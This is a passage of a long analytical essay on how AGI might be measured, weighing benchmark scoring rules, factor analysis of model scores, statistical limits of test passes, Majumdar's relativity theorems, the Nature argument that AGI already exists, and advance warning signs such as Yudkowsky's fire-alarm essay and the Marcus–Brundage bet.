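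Averaging scores lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. That is reasonable for knowledge of history and of chemistry, but less so for reasoning and memory, since many jobs require both. Hendrycks and colleagues report an average, yet they compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest components. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall with no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

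*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses a stricter rule. It scores each family of abilities by the worst result on any of its batteries, then requires every family to reach a threshold. But a minimum is sensitive to bad luck. If a system's true score is 80% on each of ten abilities and each measurement has a typical error of five points, the lowest measured score will average about 72%, and adding more tests can only lower it.

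The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is a compromise that gives a lower result when the scores are uneven. It gives GPT-5 zero because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage. If GPT-5 had earned one point out of ten for memory storage, its average would have risen from 57% to 58%, and its geometric mean from 0% to 49%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) averages over a range of rules, from lenient to strict, instead of choosing one, and puts GPT-5 at about 24%. Aguilera Briones points out that psychological theory fixes the list of abilities but leaves the weights and the combining rule to the tester.

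Averages also hide how hard the failed tasks were. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, describe two systems with the same average, one of which fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. The paper proposes ordering tasks by difficulty and calling a system general if its successes are concentrated among the easier tasks, followed by a sharp drop. A system that solves olympiad problems but can't count mugs would fail this test. However, the formula rates a system that can do only the easiest tasks as more general than one that can also do hard ones, so it would have to be used alongside a measure of capability.

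### One general factor, or several

A short battery works fairly well for people because those who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looks for the same pattern in AI, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but more than half of the scores are missing. The main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five of a general knowledge test, two mathematics tests, a programming test and a graduate-level science test.

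Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. That combination accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40% to 60% in people. Part of the difference arises because newer models are better at nearly everything, so any two tests look related in a sample that runs from old models to new ones. After Krakauer subtracted the improvement over time from each test's scores, the figure fell to 77%. An earlier study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found 66%. The general factor therefore seems real, in the sense that models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others.

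The "fall" in the title is much less certain. Using four of the tests, Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four models after that. Krakauer suggests that AI began to specialise when reasoning models arrived, and concludes that it is moving away from a single general ability. But four models are too few to show this, as Krakauer partly acknowledges. Even with random scores for four models on four tests, the first component would account for about 60% of the variation on average. Saturation could also weaken the factor, because when most models score above 90% on a test, much of the remaining difference between them is noise.

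Krakauer's other evidence of specialisation is mixed. After removing the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between tests became negative, with an average of −0.24. This average is mostly a product of the calculation rather than evidence of a trade-off between abilities. If all five tests contribute about equally to a factor, removing it forces the remaining correlations to average around −0.25, whatever the data. The correlations after subtracting the trend over time are more informative. They were 0.90 between school arithmetic and programming and 0.86 between competition mathematics and graduate science, but only 0.47 between school arithmetic and graduate science, so there may well be two clusters of ability beneath the general factor.

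A general factor describes a group of systems and doesn't show that any of them is general. A group of weak chatbots could have a very strong factor if the ones that did better on one test also did better on all the others. If every model scored 100% on every test, there would be no variation and so no factor, although each model might be an AGI. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) adds that factor analysis can't identify a unique cause of correlated scores, even in people. Similar training data could make models' scores rise together without any single underlying ability.

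The factor matters more for designing a battery, because when abilities rise together, a tester can infer some from others. Krakauer's five tests cover text-based knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, so a tester can't use them to justify skipping memory or vision, where GPT-5 lost many of its points.

### What 300 passes in a row prove

Suppose a tester draws n tasks at random and a system passes them all. If the system's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. By the usual convention, the tester can rule out any p for which that chance is below 5%, which leaves failure rates up to about 3/n.

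| Tasks, all passed | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

A system that fails 1% of the time would still get a perfect score on a battery of 300 tasks about once in 20 attempts, because 0.99^300 is 0.049. A perfect score therefore puts an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. If the system failed one of the 300 tasks, the limit would rise to about 1.6%. A 1% failure rate may be acceptable in an assistant that drafts emails, but a system that handled a million requests a day would fail 10,000 of them.

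The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, but in a battery they often aren't. The 544 questions of Humanity's First Exam, for example, come in groups of four variants. If a system that can answer one variant can always answer the other three, the exam contains only 136 separate tasks, and a perfect score would rule out failure rates above 2.2%, not 0.55%.

It also assumes that the tester drew the tasks at random from the kind of work that matters. Passing 300 tasks that each take a minute is no evidence about tasks that take a month. For AGI this is the harder problem, because nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks to draw from. Morris and colleagues think such a list is impossible and want a "living benchmark", with an agreed way to add new tasks. Dhar and colleagues argue that no fixed set of tasks stays representative, so testers should draw a new and varied sample each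 time. Because the tasks would change, a certificate from such a test would have to state when the test was done.

### Majumdar's case that AGI is relative

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns this dependence on the choice of tasks into a mathematical argument. Majumdar defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability for each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, computation and other resources. The system must meet nine conditions, including breadth, adaptation, transfer of learning from one task to another, robustness and knowing how likely it is to succeed. The breadth condition is

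P(score on a random task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

where θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of tasks that the system may fail.

The first result is that generality depends on the mix of tasks. The proof compares a world containing only a task the system does well with one containing only a task it does badly, but the point also holds for less extreme mixes. A model could be general relative to text-based office work but not relative to all human work. Majumdar concludes that predicting a date for AGI is a category error unless the forecaster says which tasks count. Khoja's forecast meets this demand fairly well, since it names a battery and a score.

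Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can destroy generality, by making any task that the system fails slightly more common. This works if the system is already close to the failure limit. If the limit is 5% and the system fails 4.9% of tasks, shifting about 0.1% of the mix to a failed task is enough to disqualify it. If the system fails 1%, the shift must be about 4%. The theorem itself requires a shift larger than δ, so it doesn't support the claim about arbitrarily small changes.

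Average scores are steadier still. If every task has a score between 0 and 1, moving 2% of the probability from some tasks to others can't change the average by more than 0.02, so a system that averages 90% would still average at least 88%. But under a worst-case rule, adding one task that the system can't do at all brings its lowest score to zero. Majumdar also shows that requiring a good average on every possible mix of tasks is the same as requiring a good score on every single task.

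Under a related theorem, a system can't be robust if some permitted change to the tasks, such as rewording them, makes it do worse on any of them. The last step of the proof holds only if the definition of robustness allows no such losses. If the definition allows the system to do worse on 5% of tasks, and rewording makes it do worse on 0.5%, the system still counts as robust.

Fragility still matters in practice. In the theorems, the size of a shift is how much probability moves between tasks, which can differ greatly from how large the change seems to a person. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged ARC puzzles without changing their logic, and models did much worse. People would hardly notice the change, but if the enlarged puzzles count as new tasks, all of the probability has moved and the limit on the average no longer helps. The shift from an exam to a real job could be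 just as large. Testers have to measure such shifts, because the theorems don't show how a particular system will perform under them.

### Whether a computer could certify AGI

Majumdar's most sweeping result is that no computable procedure can certify AGI without mistakes. It relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation about properties of what programs do, rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

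The rough argument is that for any program X, we can write a new program that runs X first and behaves like an AGI only if X finishes. A perfect AGI detector would then reveal whether X ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every X, so a perfect detector can't exist.

This doesn't rule out certifying particular systems. Rice's theorem also implies that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever crash, yet engineers can prove that particular programs won't. A certifier of AGI could likewise be right about the systems that companies build and return "don't know" for strange ones. The proof also has a gap, because the trick with X needs programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's definition admits only systems that stay within a fixed budget. If the list of tasks is finite and the time limit is fixed, a tester could in principle run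 the system on every task.

The theorem doesn't rule out statistical confidence about one system. Suppose the definition allows a failure rate of 1% and a system's true rate is 5%. Its chance of passing 300 random tasks in a row is about one in five million, so a tester would almost certainly find that it falls short. Systems very close to the limit are hard to classify from any finite sample, as with any pass mark.

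Majumdar also concludes that schemes for AI self-improvement are "ill-posed" if they depend on a system certifying that it or its successor is an AGI, because a system can't certify this in general. Few schemes would need such a certificate, since a system that designs a successor could test both versions on the same sample of tasks and keep the better one. Majumdar accepts that systems can improve in this way. The comparison would be as uncertain as a human tester's, including the risk that the sample leaves out the tasks that matter.

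## Judging by accumulated evidence instead of a single test

People judge one another's intelligence without giving each other tests. After an hour of working with a new colleague, most of us have a fair idea of whether the person can think. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Nature, February 2026), the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen apply this method to machines and conclude that AGI already exists. Their paper appeared seven months before OpenAI's president spoke of an "AGI era".

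### The case that AGI already exists

Chen and the others start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. But in passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that general intelligence has no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. People can still recognise clear cases. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however well it calculates.

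We judge whether other people understand something by how they converse and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and each success makes the inference safer. "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates," Chen and colleagues write, and they think the same applies to machines.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. It means comparing the possible explanations of the evidence and accepting the one that accounts for it best. If a stranger solves a physics problem, translates a poem and gives good advice about a family quarrel, general intelligence explains all three successes, while a good memory for physics explains only the first.

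According to Johnson, the four researchers name four things that general intelligence does not require:

- Perfection, since even experts have gaps in their own fields.
- Mastery of every subject, which no person has.
- A human way of thinking, because the brain is only one possible design for an intelligent system.
- Superintelligence, or abilities beyond those of people.

They also set aside speed, efficiency and profitability, which they regard as possible results of intelligence rather than part of it. They then sort the evidence into three tiers.

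| Tier | What a system has to do | Their verdict on the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test | Show basic literacy and hold an adequate conversation | Reached |
| Expert | Win olympiad gold medals, solve PhD-level problems in several fields, reason competently about creative and practical matters | Reached |
| Superhuman | Make revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not required, since few people do this |

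Most people never reach the expert tier, so Chen and colleagues say we credit individual humans with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than the models already provide. They conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reached a similar verdict in 2023. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema, they compared the models of that time to ENIAC, a slow machine from 1945 that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Their case rested on breadth alone, whereas the 2026 argument also requires depth, meaning strong performance in each area.

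### Parrots, world models, bodies and goals

Olympiad organisers write new problems every year, so the expert-tier results count against the prediction that language models must fail on truly new problems. That prediction comes from the familiar objection that the models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text. If critics ask for revolutionary discoveries instead, Chen and colleagues answer that we don't require them of individual people.

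Two commenters with backgrounds in machine learning put the objection more carefully on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), arguing that models can interpolate, filling gaps between the examples they have seen, but can't extrapolate beyond them. Another commenter replied that this distinction is hard to apply to language models, because their inputs vary in so many ways at once that almost any new input falls outside the range of the examples. By that measure, the models extrapolate all the time.

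The blog's host, Brian Leiter, gave a narrower example. Language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, because judges sometimes act on policy or political preferences that they leave out of the written opinions the models learn from. This is a limit, but a reader attributed it to ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. That seems right, since a gifted student who had read only those opinions would make the same mistake.

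A second objection is that AI models have no world model, an internal representation of how their surroundings work. Chen and the others reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. On this view, a system that can predict what happens to a candle under a glass jar, and what would happen if the jar had a hole in it, has a model of that small part of the world. Ali Hasan objected in the Daily Nous comments that this conflicts with John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding them. That person could answer questions about candles and jars too. The reply therefore works only for someone who already accepts that good enough predictions amount to understanding.

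Chen and the others argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, since people would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio. They also mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Will Conner, another commenter, objected that Hawking did have a body, and that critics care about bodies because an intelligent being has to respond to feedback from its environment. Daniel Story argued that if AGI means doing almost all the cognitive tasks that humans do, and some of those tasks involve controlling a body, the radio alien may be intelligent without being an AGI. Chen and the others could avoid this problem by restricting their definition to tasks that don't involve movement, as DeepMind's levels do, but the definition would then be less useful for judging whether AI can take over human work.

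The last of these objections is that language models don't form goals of their own. Chen and the others accept this but compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when somebody consulted it. A commenter on Leiter Reports argued that an oracle isn't enough. Nobody specifies the task in a new and open-ended situation, so a general intelligence must be able to work out what is worth doing. If it can't, the commenter argued, the generality belongs to the person who chooses the questions. Another commenter doubted that this limit is permanent. Reasoning models already set themselves subgoals and return to them after a dead end, and companies have commercial and safety reasons for not selling systems that choose their own aims.

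Chen and the others also reject the objection that models need far more examples than children do. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year. That is true of skill at chess, but Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. As with goals, more evidence about what the models can do won't settle the disagreement.

### Whether people and language models are comparable black boxes

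In *AI and the human mind*, a letter later published in Nature, Vannacci (2026) attacks the comparison with other people. Vannacci argues that Chen and the others treat humans and language models as black boxes to be judged by their outputs, although only the human mind is one. Nobody fully understands how the mind produces thought, so we have no rival explanation for intelligent human behaviour. But engineers designed language models, and we know that they work by statistically predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain the models' behaviour without supposing that they understand anything. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

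No machine could meet that demand. Everything a computer does follows from its program and its inputs, so its behaviour could always be fully explained in principle, even if it outdid every human at everything. A mechanical explanation also doesn't rule out an ability. Deep Blue played chess well, even though engineers can trace every step by which it chose a move.

"Token prediction" also explains less than it seems to. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), people often mistake the way developers train a base model for a complete account of the finished system, which may also use tools and act on the results. Even for the base model, the training goal doesn't reveal what the network learned. The small network that Nanda's team analysed, described in the second section, had learned to add using trigonometry, which nobody could have inferred from its training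 goal. Bergen similarly admitted in Johnson's article that researchers have built very capable systems without understanding why their efforts succeeded.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a stronger version of the point on Daily Nous. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree. If the shopper learns that many people have been making convincing imitations, a glance is no longer enough, although the apple looks the same. Developers have likewise spent years building machines that produce human-sounding text. Maudlin concludes that treating a machine's answers as weaker evidence than a person's is ordinary good reasoning, not prejudice.

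In terms of Bayes' rule, the imitations raise the chance that a non-general system passes, which lowers the likelihood ratio. The starting probability also matters. Suppose we are 99% sure that an adult stranger has general intelligence and 20% sure that a machine does. If a conversation has the same likelihood ratio of 1.9 for both, it raises our confidence to 99.5% for the stranger and only 32% for the machine. Chen and the others are right that we accept people on weaker evidence, but we already know so much about people that this doesn't show we apply a double standard.

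Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, give examples of similar behaviour from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they had not seen before, but nobody credits them with flexible reasoning about people. In a more recent study, language models rated the reliability of news outlets and often reached the same verdicts as human judges. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, the humans tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, whereas the models tended to answer confidently.

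That second result is good evidence of a weakness, but it doesn't require looking inside the models. Their confidence is part of their behaviour, and the difference appeared once researchers recorded more than the final verdict. Someone who judges by behaviour can take the result as a reason to observe more kinds of behaviour. It would count against judging by behaviour only if two systems could behave alike in every situation and still differ in intelligence. The standard example is Block's look-up machine, which nobody could build.

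### Strange intelligence

Other critics doubt that intelligence is a single thing that evidence could establish. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post in reply to the Nature article, describes human-level intelligence as a mixed collection of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the article's title may be yes in one sense and no in another. A commenter on Leiter Reports compared "intelligence" with "game", a word that people use well without a definition that fits every case. If aliens arrived whose favourite pastime was staring at a rock, the meaning of "game" would not settle whether that pastime was one.

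Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, develop this doubt into a theory. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Any system will do well with some goals and badly with others. An overall score would depend on how these are weighted, and another equally reasonable set of weights would give a very different score. There is therefore no single scale on which AI could pass a human level.

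Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" if it resembles ours in either what it does or how it does it. AI is "strange" in both respects. They expect it to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within the same subject.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image-recognition programs. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person sees the change, yet a program that had labelled it correctly then gives an absurd answer. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. Critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs understood nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel instead compare them with optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence. They conclude that neither a bizarre failure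 on one task nor a high score on an IQ test settles whether a system has general intelligence.

This partly supports Chen and the others, who also deny that an intelligent machine must think as we do, but it weakens their use of human examinations. If AI is strange, a model's gold medal in mathematics is weak evidence that it can read a clock or follow a recipe, so those abilities need separate tests.

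### Ten results or one

How much several test results strengthen the evidence depends on whether they are independent. The worked example in the third section started with a 20% probability that a system is general. It used a test that 95% of general systems and 50% of others would pass, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.9. If the results of several tests are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply.

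| Independent tests passed | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 32% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 47% |
| 3 | 6.9 | 63% |
| 5 | 25 | 86% |
| 10 | 613 | 99.4% |

Ten weak tests can therefore provide strong evidence together even if none does alone. But suppose that all ten results have one cause, such as whether the training data covered this whole family of tests. A system that passes the first test will then pass the other nine. Those nine results add no evidence, so the ratio stays at 1.9 and the probability at 32%.

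Most real cases fall between these extremes, and even a little dependence between tests can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose that one non-general system in ten has practised so much on this kind of test that it passes all ten tests. The others pass each test 44% of the time, so about half of all non-general systems still pass any given test. Ten passes now raise the probability that a system is general to about 60%, not 99%. More tests of the same kind can't help much, because the well-practised systems will pass those too. The likelihood ratio can never exceed 10, so the probability can't rise above 71%.

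Results are independent in the required sense if, among systems that aren't general, those that pass one test are no more likely than the rest to pass the next, and the same holds among general systems. General systems can pass many tests because they are general without violating this condition, since generality is the hypothesis being tested, but other shared causes of passing do violate it.

Test results can overstate an AI's generality if the questions have leaked into its training data. A commenter on Leiter Reports pointed out that companies collect so much of the internet that this happens to public test questions even if nobody means to cheat. Results can also mislead when training focuses on tasks a computer can mark. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that automatic proof-checking has helped AI far more in mathematics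 than in fields such as medicine or business, where answers are harder to verify. Ten successes in mathematics are therefore weaker evidence of generality than one success in each of ten unlike fields.

Personal impressions can share a cause too. The forum post *AGI is Here*, written in February 2026 after two weeks with the newest models, reached much the same verdict as the Nature article, largely because the writer could delegate so much programming to them. A reader replied that the models' competence drops steeply outside coding. If so, similar reports from many programmers may all reflect the models' skill at programming, and should not be counted as independent evidence of general ability.

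A tester can do several things to make results more independent:

- Write new tasks after the model's training has ended, and keep them private.
- Choose tasks with different shortcuts. Memorised answers may help with a written exam, but they won't help much with running a shop for a month.
- Take away information that the task requires and see whether the score falls. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, so they can't have been getting those answers in the intended way.
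- Collect all the results from one system. The AGI Society noted that an unreleased and stronger OpenAI model produced the company's Navier–Stokes proof in September, so the proof was not direct evidence about Astra, the model that people were calling AGI.

By these standards, the results that Chen and colleagues cite are stronger evidence than a single observation, because a model can't use the same trick to chat, prove theorems and write fiction. But every model learned all three skills largely from the same body of text, so the results are weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent.

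The count also has to include both successes and failures, although enthusiasts tend to list the successes and sceptics the failures. The next table again assumes ten independent tests and a 20% starting probability. The middle column still assumes that a general system passes each test 95% of the time. The last column lowers this to 80%, because Chilson and Schwitzgebel's account might lead us to expect a strange intelligence to have more blind spots on tests designed for people.

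| Tests passed out of ten | If general systems pass 95% | If general systems pass 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 96% |
| 9 | 89% | 87% |
| 8 | 30% | 63% |
| 7 | 2% | 30% |

After eight passes and two failures, one observer should think the system is probably not general and the other that it probably is, even though both started from the same probability. They disagree only about how often a general machine would fail at something easy, and nobody has a sample of undisputed AGIs in which to measure that rate.

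### Whether superhuman evidence would end the debate

Chen and colleagues don't require superhuman achievements, but they predict that such achievements would end reasonable debate about whether a machine has general intelligence. Their prediction has some logic, because a discovery nobody has made can't be in the training text. A revolutionary breakthrough would therefore nearly rule out the possibility that the machine had memorised the answer.

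It wouldn't rule out the explanation that the machine is brilliant but narrow, as Deep Blue was. Several critics also hold views that no achievement could change. By Vannacci's criterion, a breakthrough that came from token prediction would show nothing. When a Daily Nous reader asked Maudlin whether good enough results could ever be sufficient on their own, he answered, "No, of course not." *Why machines will still not rule the world*, an essay from October 2026, maintains that AGI is impossible. Someone certain of that starts from a probability of zero, which stays at zero when multiplied by any likelihood ratio. Chen and the others could call such critics unreasonable, but their prediction can't fail if everyone who remains unconvinced counts as unreasonable.

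In November 2026, two days after a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Marcus wrote that the result did not mean AGI had arrived.

The tiers are part of the difficulty, because they assume that a system at the top can also do everything lower down. Testers can't assume this of a strange intelligence, so they need evidence from the lower tiers even when it achieves a superhuman result.

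## Achievements named in advance as warning signs

Both sides of the argument over AGI usually decide what a result means after they have seen it. Enthusiasts point to the most impressive thing AI has just done, and sceptics explain why it was easier than it looked. Naming an achievement beforehand, and saying what it would show, makes it harder for either side to choose an interpretation that suits its view.

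Bayes' rule shows how much naming a problem in advance can matter. Suppose there are 100 hard problems, and a narrow AI system has an independent 5% chance of solving each by a trick that works only on that problem. A general system has a 60% chance at each. If somebody names one problem in advance and an AI solves it, the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.05, or 12, and someone who gave the system a 20% chance of being general should now give it 75%. But a narrow system has a 99.4% chance of solving at least one of the 100, so someone who waits to see which problem is solved will nearly always have a success to cite, and that success is almost no evidence that the system is general.

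Naming too many signs brings the problem back. With 20 named achievements, a narrow system will reach at least one 64% of the time, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6 and the 20% probability rises only to 28%.

A useful warning sign must be clear enough that both sides would agree on whether it has happened. Somebody also has to explain why the achievement bears on the threshold, because otherwise critics can accept the result and deny that it matters. If the sign is meant to prompt action, people need to agree beforehand on what they will do.

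*The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an article that proposed three "canaries", named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. They were AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and systems that can answer complex questions in conversation. Chatbots now do the last of these. Driverless cars carry passengers only in some cities, so people can still disagree about whether driving is "fully" autonomous. The canaries were meant to show when to start paying attention, which gives little guidance on what to do next.

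### The smoke-filled room

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes the best-known argument against waiting for a sign. It starts from a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. The usual explanation is that people try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, so everyone sees only calm people.

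Yudkowsky argues that no event short of AGI itself will make it socially safe to act as though AGI were near. By contrast, a fire alarm makes it socially safe to leave a building, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. He attributes this to common knowledge: everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. Impressive results will be evidence that AGI is approaching, as smoke is evidence of fire, but he thinks people will be able to dispute every one of them.

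His historical examples are of people unusually well placed to see a breakthrough coming. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. A problem feels fifty years away to someone who can't see how to solve it, whether the solution is two years off or really fifty. Outsiders are even worse placed to predict the date, because it depends on what the best-informed people know.

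Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI would not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles described in the third section, on which programs were then scoring 50% to 60%. Within months, a new method had reached about 70%. If experts struggle to name something AI will not do within two years, it is hard to trust their confidence about what it will not do for decades.

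The essay also explains why early successes tend to disappoint. People misjudge how hard tasks are, and the first tasks AI masters will be those whose difficulty they most overestimated. Yudkowsky therefore took Deep Blue's victory mainly as a discovery about chess. He found AlphaGo, which beat a leading Go player in 2016, more informative about AI because its methods were less specific to the game. But he didn't know whether it meant AGI was ten years away, and he argued nobody else did either.

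He also doubted that a clear sign would help much. An institution that ignores a danger thirty years away is probably making several mistakes, and new evidence won't correct them all. As a test, he suggested that people who feel too uncertain to act imagine that everyone on Earth shares their estimate of when AGI will arrive and agrees on the right response. If they would then feel comfortable acting, uncertainty about the date isn't holding them back.

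### Whether anyone needs an alarm

Grace (2021), who studies AI forecasts, agrees that embarrassment makes people slow to respond to danger, but doubts that alarms solve the problem even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by unresponsive actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. In a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, possibly because diners didn't want to leave before they had finished or paid, though Grace is not sure how well supported that explanation is.

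In her account, worry about a danger normally builds gradually as evidence accumulates and discussion grows. A few people speak up early and put up with looking silly, which makes it easier for the next ones. Social pressure slows this down without stopping it. A LessWrong summary of her argument, also titled *Beyond fire alarms*, lists climate change, the ozone hole, genetic engineering, COVID and nuclear weapons as dangers that people came to take seriously without any single moment when worry became acceptable.

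So far, public talk about AGI has gone more as Grace expected. Yudkowsky thought that saying AGI was ten years away might become acceptable only very shortly before it arrived. By 2026 a company president was announcing an "AGI era" and Nature had published an argument that AGI already existed, and no single event had made such talk respectable. This would also fit Yudkowsky's account if AGI is about to arrive. He has been right that sceptics would keep disagreeing, but their objections have changed. He predicted that they would still be pointing out, near the end, that no AI wrote computer science papers or held a sensible conversation, and AI now does both.

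Grace also suggests that an alarm could help in a more modest way, by giving cautious people something objective to point to. She compares it to a hypochondriac with a device that measures blood oxygen, who is more believable because somebody else built the device. A sign named in advance could work in the same way, even if it doesn't convince everybody. If someone wrote down years ago what would make them worry, and it then happens, others can't easily dismiss their worry as a passing panic.

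### Mapping which abilities depend on which

Most warning signs are one person's guess. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a procedure for finding them with a varied group of experts. The group first lists milestones on the way to some major change, such as human-level AI. Each expert should keep to their own field, so machine-learning researchers describe the limits of their methods, and psychologists describe human abilities that machines lack. The group then draws an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. The warning signs, or canaries, are the milestones with many outgoing arrows and the bottlenecks, which block the way to something important.

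Suppose the experts decide that reliable memory over several weeks would help AI to run long projects, learn a job by doing it and supervise other systems, while better chart-reading would help only with office work. Memory is then the better canary, because it has three outgoing arrows on the map and chart-reading has only one. The experts don't need to know when AI will acquire this memory, since the map shows only that several other advances become more likely once it does.

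Cremer and Whittlestone also want the response to be planned. Regulators could monitor research on a canary, and citizens could debate it in organised meetings while there is still time to influence what follows. In their example, progress at detecting emotion in text might warn that bots able to manipulate voters are close.

They admit that drawing such a map could be as much work as a full research project. They also take encouragement from the way human abilities develop in sequence, each unlocking others, but AI has not followed the human order. Models won olympiad medals while they still made mistakes in counting coffee mugs, whereas a map drawn in 2021 might well have put reliable counting first.

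The method separates impressive achievements from enabling ones. A proof of a famous theorem usually enables few other achievements. It may show that an AI has acquired an underlying ability, such as keeping a very long argument free of mistakes, and under this method that ability is what to watch for.

### Ten tasks and a bet

In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet on ten tasks. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sorts the tasks by how demanding they would be for people.

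| Who can do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its characters, conflicts and twists; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
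| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. By January 2025, 54 people had answered *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, and they gave him a 17% chance.

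The bet is more clearly linked to the threshold than most signs are, because both men agreed in advance that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. The outcome is less clearly defined, because a panel of judges has broad discretion. The panel may count a task that no system has actually done if about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work would be enough to do it. The terms allow some tailoring to each task, but not ten separate systems.

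The judges will rule only after the deadline, so any count in December 2026 is informal. The evidence is strongest for the video game and mathematics tasks, but it doesn't meet the bet's terms for either. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people typically need, but those are small grid games and the bet covers almost any video game. Claude has written very long proofs that a computer can check, but the clarified version of the mathematics task requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different fields. The film task looks more doubtful because many of the best models' remaining errors involve vision.

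Even if AI manages all six of the ordinary and expert tasks, Brundage still needs two of the last four. Converting proofs is the most likely of these, and the other would depend on whether the judges call a book Pulitzer-calibre, a screenplay Oscar-calibre or a discovery Nobel-calibre, and on how much human help they overlook. The vaguest tasks on the list could therefore decide the bet. They are also the weakest tests of ordinary human intelligence, since hardly any people can do them.

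### Metaculus's questions on general AI

Metaculus has tried to define general AI precisely enough for forecasters to bet their reputations on it. Its question about "weakly general" AI asks when a single system will meet all of these conditions:

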